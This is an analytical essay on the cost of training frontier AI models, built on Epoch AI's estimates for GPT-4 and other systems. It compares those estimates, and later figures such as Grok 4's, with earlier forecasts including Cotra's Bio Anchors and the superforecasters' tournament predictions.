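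The evidence for the factor is patchy. OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3 with compute equal to 14% of the main run, so the factor for that model is at least 1.14. For BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, smaller versions used about 63% of the total compute, which implies a factor of 2.7. Meta's OPT team put total compute at roughly twice that of the largest run. By one estimate, experiments across Meta's AI infrastructure used half as much compute as training. The upper limit of 4 rests on a judgement that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

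To estimate staff costs, Epoch AI multiplied the number of people credited on each model's paper by the share of their time they spent on the model, their yearly pay and the length of the project. Except for Gemini Ultra, it assumed that each person spent 5% to 80% of a full-time job on the model, with a median of 20%. Pay, based on two salary websites, ranged from $210,000 to $690,000 a year including company shares, with a median of $330,000. The GPT-4 paper credits 284 people, who at the median values amount to 57 full-time employees costing about $19 million a year.

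By this method, staff account for 29% to 49% of development cost when equity is included and 19% to 33% when it is not. With equity included, hardware makes up 47% to 64% of the total and energy 2% to 6%. *Report on frontier model training*, an outside analysis that draws partly on leaks, gives a broadly similar breakdown, with GPUs as a slim majority of the cost and power as a small part.

The staff share did not change much between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Cottier and colleagues advise against projecting the share forward because they have estimates for only four models.

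Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, but that figure is doubtful. Google credited 941 people, and Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much each of them worked on the model. They assigned the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors" a median of about 1% of a full-time job, and still thought the staff estimate might be too high. The hardware estimate uses the low guess for the cost of TPUs. Either error would make the staff share too high.

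### What "over $100 million" could mean for GPT-4

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given the only official hint of GPT-4's cost. According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, when someone at an MIT event asked him about a rumoured $100 million, he said it had cost more than that and did not elaborate.

| What the cost covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
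|---|---|
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud prices | $78 million |
| Amortized hardware for all of development | $90 million |
| All of development, including energy and staff with equity | roughly $140 million to $190 million |

The last row follows from the $90 million for hardware and its 47% to 64% share of development cost. Altman's answer fits this row best, since both estimates for the final run are below $100 million. His answer would also make sense if he was counting rented compute for experiments, or if the final run cost more than Cottier and colleagues estimate. It therefore suggests that OpenAI spent more than $40 million on GPT-4 in total, but it doesn't confirm any one estimate.

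### Uncertainty and checks against reported costs

Cottier and colleagues simulated the combined effect of errors in their inputs. They found with 90% confidence that the true amortized cost of a model trained on GPUs is between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate. For GPT-4, that means $12 million to $160 million. The range for TPU models is 0.2 to 5 times. For GPUs, acquisition costs are more certain than amortized costs, at 0.5 to 2 times the estimate, because they do not depend on the length of the run or the rate of depreciation.

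The largest sources of error are the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours, which could be off by a factor of three. More careful estimation can't remove much of this uncertainty while developers keep their training details private. In its current database, Epoch AI describes even its "confident" records of training compute as accurate only to within a factor of three.

Few developers publish both their computing resources and their costs, so Cottier and colleagues could check the method on only two models.

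For BLOOM, Epoch AI started from a €3 million grant for the whole project. The final training run used 37% of the project's energy, so Epoch AI assigned it 37% of the grant, about $1.2 million. That figure falls between its amortized estimate of $800,000 or $900,000 (the paper gives both figures) and its cloud estimate of $2 million, somewhat closer to the amortized one. But the comparison assumes that spending was proportional to energy use, and BLOOM's developers gave only a broad range for the project, equivalent to $2 million to $5 million of cloud computing.

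The estimates were less accurate for OPT-175B. Meta's training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million is 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 is 65% too low. The cloud estimate may be the fairer comparison, since an hourly charge may resemble a rental price more than a share of the purchase price. Both checks concern models trained on A100s for about $2 million or less, so they provide little evidence of the methods' accuracy for TPUs or for runs as large as GPT-4's.

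Some omissions push all the estimates down. Cottier and colleagues leave out data center buildings, maintenance, operations staff, the purchase of training data and interest on loans. The amortized figures also leave out any value the hardware loses before a run starts or while it sits idle between jobs. In the GPT-4 calculation, the cluster loses about $345 million of its $800 million value before training begins. Some of that loss may predate OpenAI's cluster, since the calculation starts from the chip's release rather than its purchase, and some should be charged to other work done on the same chips. But if the chips sat idle for any of that time, the value they lost was still a cost, and the $40 million figure doesn't include it.

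## Spending forecasts compared with the estimates and with later spending

In Epoch AI's 2023 report, Cottier found that Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for the most expensive training run of 2025 looked about ten times too high. Extrapolating from Minerva's estimated cost gives about $60 million at the start of 2025 at the growth rate for all systems, and about $10 million at the slower rate for large-scale systems. Cottier suspected that the Minerva estimate was too low, so he also tried a starting cost ten times higher, which gave $130 million at the slower rate.

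Cottier corrected for likely errors to reach his best guess of $380 million for 2025, which is closer to Cotra's forecast than this comparison makes it seem.

Cottier also thought that spending growth might be slowing sooner than Cotra had expected. Cotra assumed growth of 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year after 2025, but the estimated cost of large-scale systems had grown by only 0.2 OOM a year since 2015. According to Hadshar, Cotra became less confident in 2022 that anyone would do a $1 billion training run by 2025. The 2024 revision found that the cost of the largest models was growing 2.4-fold (0.38 OOM) a year, which removed most of the evidence for an early slowdown.

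### Where the 2024 trend crosses Cotra's path

Cottier and colleagues did not compare their results with Bio Anchors, so the dates below are not theirs. They come from extending the paper's growth rates from March 2023, when OpenAI published GPT-4. The start of 2025 is 1.8 years later, so the amortized cost by then is:

$40 million × 2.4^1.8 ≈ $190 million

That is about a fifth of Cotra's $1 billion, but it grows much faster than Cotra's path, which doubles every two years.

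| Measure | GPT-4 | Yearly growth | Start of 2025 | Passes $1 billion | Overtakes Cotra's path | Passes $233 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | 2.4× | $190 million | late 2026 | early 2028 | early 2033 |
| Cloud rental | $78 million | 2.5× | $410 million | end of 2025 | mid-2026 | late 2031 |
| Hardware acquisition | $800 million | 2.5× | $4.2 billion | mid-2023 | before 2025 | 2029 |
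| Cotra's path | n/a | 1.4× | $1 billion | 2025 | n/a | 2040 |

The amortized cost overtakes Cotra's path at about $3 billion. This happens in late 2026 if the cost grows 2.9x a year and in 2030 if it grows 2.0x, the two ends of the paper's 90% interval. At those rates, the cost of a run would reach $233 billion between 2031 and 2035. There is good reason to doubt that the trend can last that long, because GPT-4's hardware cost 20 times as much as the run, and at that ratio a $233 billion run would need a cluster worth more than $4 trillion.

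Cloud rental cost is probably the closest match to what Cotra was forecasting. In remarks that Hadshar quotes, Cotra said the 2020 forecast priced compute at the rental rate for a V100, about $1 an hour. Cotra also dated training runs by when they finished, which for GPT-4 was August 2022, seven months before publication. Counting from that date, the rental cost trend reaches about $690 million at the start of 2025 and passes Cotra's forecast later that year. Cotra's starting figure is therefore less than 1.5 times the trend on this definition, compared with five times on another.

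### The tournament forecasts

The superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About 30 superforecasters predicted how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Hadshar calculated that their median for 2050 implied spending would double every 8.4 years. At that pace, the largest run of 2050 would cost about $300 million. The high end of their forecasts rose from $70 million for 2024 to about $1 billion for 2050.

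Hadshar also collected the teams' reasons. Many forecasters took the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. One team thought costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for years, because DeepMind's AlphaZero and Google's PaLM seemed to have cost about the same. DeepMind's early game-playing systems also flattened the large-scale trend in the 2023 report. Other forecasters expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold costs down, or pointed to a shortage of training text and budget cuts at Meta and Google.

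GPT-4's training cost had already passed the median forecast when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022. The forecasters could not have known this, because OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023.

In January 2023, Cottier took Minerva to be the most expensive known training run and was more than 70% confident that no secret run of 2022 had cost more. He also thought it about 60% likely that the true maximum cost was below $32 million. GPT-4 cost about 12 times as much as his estimate for Minerva.

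Cotra had allowed for secret runs, and her expectation of an $80 million run by the end of 2021 was more accurate. If rental prices are the right measure, GPT-4 cost roughly that much, eight months later than she expected.

The superforecasters underestimated other kinds of AI progress too. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the tournament, the organizers looked at four tests of AI ability, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts had given them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. For training costs, such a rule would have helped only with the right data, since extending the trend from Minerva gave just $60 million for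 2025.

### Has anyone carried out a billion-dollar run?

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They added that this could happen sooner, because their estimates might be too low. In an April 2024 interview that they cite, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

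Epoch AI had published a much steeper projection the same month. Its chart in Fortune (2024) showed the hardware cost of training the most expensive models reaching $140 billion by 2030, with a very wide range. Sevilla called the central line "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Growth of 2.4x a year from GPT-4's amortized cost gives only about $15 billion at the start of 2030.

The best-documented large run since then is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million chip-hours on H100s, the NVIDIA chip that followed the A100, and cost $490 million. Epoch AI got the same cost from rental prices of about $2 per chip-hour as from hardware depreciation plus electricity. For models up to 2023, rental estimates had averaged twice the amortized ones. The chip-hours are uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from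 xAI's often vague public statements.

Grok 4 makes it possible to check the earlier forecasts, although it came out half a year after the date they refer to:

| Forecast | Year made | Largest run around the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, median | 2022 | $35 million |
| Extrapolation from Minerva | 2023 | $60 million |
| Amortized trend from GPT-4 | 2024 | $190 million |
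| Cottier's best guess | 2023 | $380 million |
| Cotra | 2020 | $1 billion |

Cottier's best guess came closest, even though it relied heavily on intuition. If the cost of the largest run grew 2.4-fold a year, Grok 4's $490 million corresponds to about $320 million at the start of 2025. By that estimate, Cotra's figure was about three times too high, and the superforecasters' median was about nine times too low. The forecasts use dollars from different years, but inflation is too small to change this ranking.

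There is less evidence for 2026. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* shows the highest amortized cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, which puts it close to the Grok 4 estimate. The 2.4x trend would have reached about $720 million by then. The shortfall may mean that growth has slowed, or that the developers of more expensive models have not published enough for anyone to estimate their cost.

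So no known training run had cost $1 billion by July 2026 on the amortized measure, and Grok 4 cost about half that at rental prices too. Amodei's figures look too high if he meant either measure. Cottier and colleagues assumed he meant the amortized cost.

Even if xAI trained Grok 4 for 200 days, 246 million chip-hours would require about 51,000 H100s. Buying them at $30,000 per chip, including servers and networking, would cost about $1.5 billion.

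### The final run as a share of spending

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. Epoch AI reached the $500 million figure by estimating the rental cost of the final runs for models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. The remaining $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. OpenAI spent roughly another $2 billion on serving users, so final runs made up about 7% of its total compute spending.

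Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these documents to check whether OpenAI was unusual:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
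| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax's spending fits this hypothesis, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

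These shares are much lower than Cottier and colleagues assumed. They multiplied the final run's compute by 2.2, with an upper limit of 4, to account for development, which makes the final run at least 25% of the total. OpenAI's 9.6% implies a factor of about ten. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a company's research budget also covers work unrelated to any released model. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so they take a larger share of the money than of the FLOP. Even so, the factor of 2.2 is probably too low for recent models. OpenAI's factor is also at the top of Cotra's two-to-tenfold range for a whole project, even before counting salaries and data.

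Total compute spending has also grown faster than the trend for final runs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At Anthropic's 2026 rate of nearly $40 billion a year, a $1 billion run would take about 2.5% of the annual budget. If Anthropic spent 7% of that budget on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, they would receive about $2.8 billion a year. A billion-dollar run could easily have happened without enough public evidence to estimate its cost.

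The cost of the final run is therefore a poor measure of what a company spends on AI, but it is the right quantity to compare with Bio Anchors, which is about single runs. Cotra's "willingness to spend" is a maximum, so the largest observed run sets only a lower limit on it. A company that spends ten times as much on experiments and serving users as on final runs could shift some of that compute into one much larger run if it expected a large enough return.

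### Spending growth and the larger error in Bio Anchors

In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extends Bio Anchors to include AI systems speeding up AI research. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander used Crox's figures to review Cotra's forecast. In Crox's figures, spending grew 1.7x a year, compared with 1.4x in Cotra's forecast, and Alexander judged Cotra "pretty close" on this input.

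The 1.7x can be consistent with the 2.4x of Cottier and colleagues, because Alexander counts longer training runs separately from spending. If a developer trains for twice as long on the same chips, it buys no new hardware, but the run's amortized cost doubles because it uses up twice as much of the hardware's value.

In Alexander's figures, training compute grows 3.6x a year. Growth in spending contributes a factor of 1.7, and cheaper compute contributes about 1.4, based on the price-performance trend in the 2024 paper. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 for longer training runs. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.5 gives growth of about 2.6x a year in amortized cost, which is within the paper's 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

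The direct evidence on hardware purchases fits less well. Cottier and colleagues note that the length of training runs was growing by a factor of 1.2 a year, which would imply that hardware spending doubled each year. Their estimates of acquisition cost grew 2.5-fold a year. They attribute the difference to the two calculations covering different models.

2.4x is the better comparison for judging Cotra's forecast, because she forecast the compute cost of a single run. That cost rises when the run gets longer, so her 1.4x already had to account for longer runs. Alexander also credits Cotra with more or less predicting the boom in data center construction, but much of that construction serves other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users combined.

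Alexander's main finding still holds after this correction. Algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given result, was about 3x a year, while Cotra had assumed about 1.3x. Over ten years, that error compounds to a factor of more than 4,000. The error in spending growth compounds to a factor of about 200 if the true rate is 2.4x, and about 6 if it is 1.7x.

Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers improve faster on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where more improvements remain to be discovered. Cotra had warned that the rate of progress was the input she had spent the least time on.

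Critics object that the assumed compute requirement matters more than any growth rate. Hadshar makes a version of this point, arguing that with a low enough requirement, transformative AI could arrive very soon even if spending grows as slowly as the superforecasters expect. In Cotra's model, ignoring better algorithms and the spending ceiling, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by about 3.7 years. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year instead, the delay is two years. Cotra's biological comparisons span about 13 orders of magnitude, so the choice among them can move the date by decades at either growth rate.

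Alexander thinks the choice made little difference, because the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain handling tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the model's result.

Davidson's model originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox updated the growth of compute and algorithms in the model, which moved the date to late 2034. Separately, Crox lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a rough guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone had a larger effect, moving the date from around 2040 to 2032.
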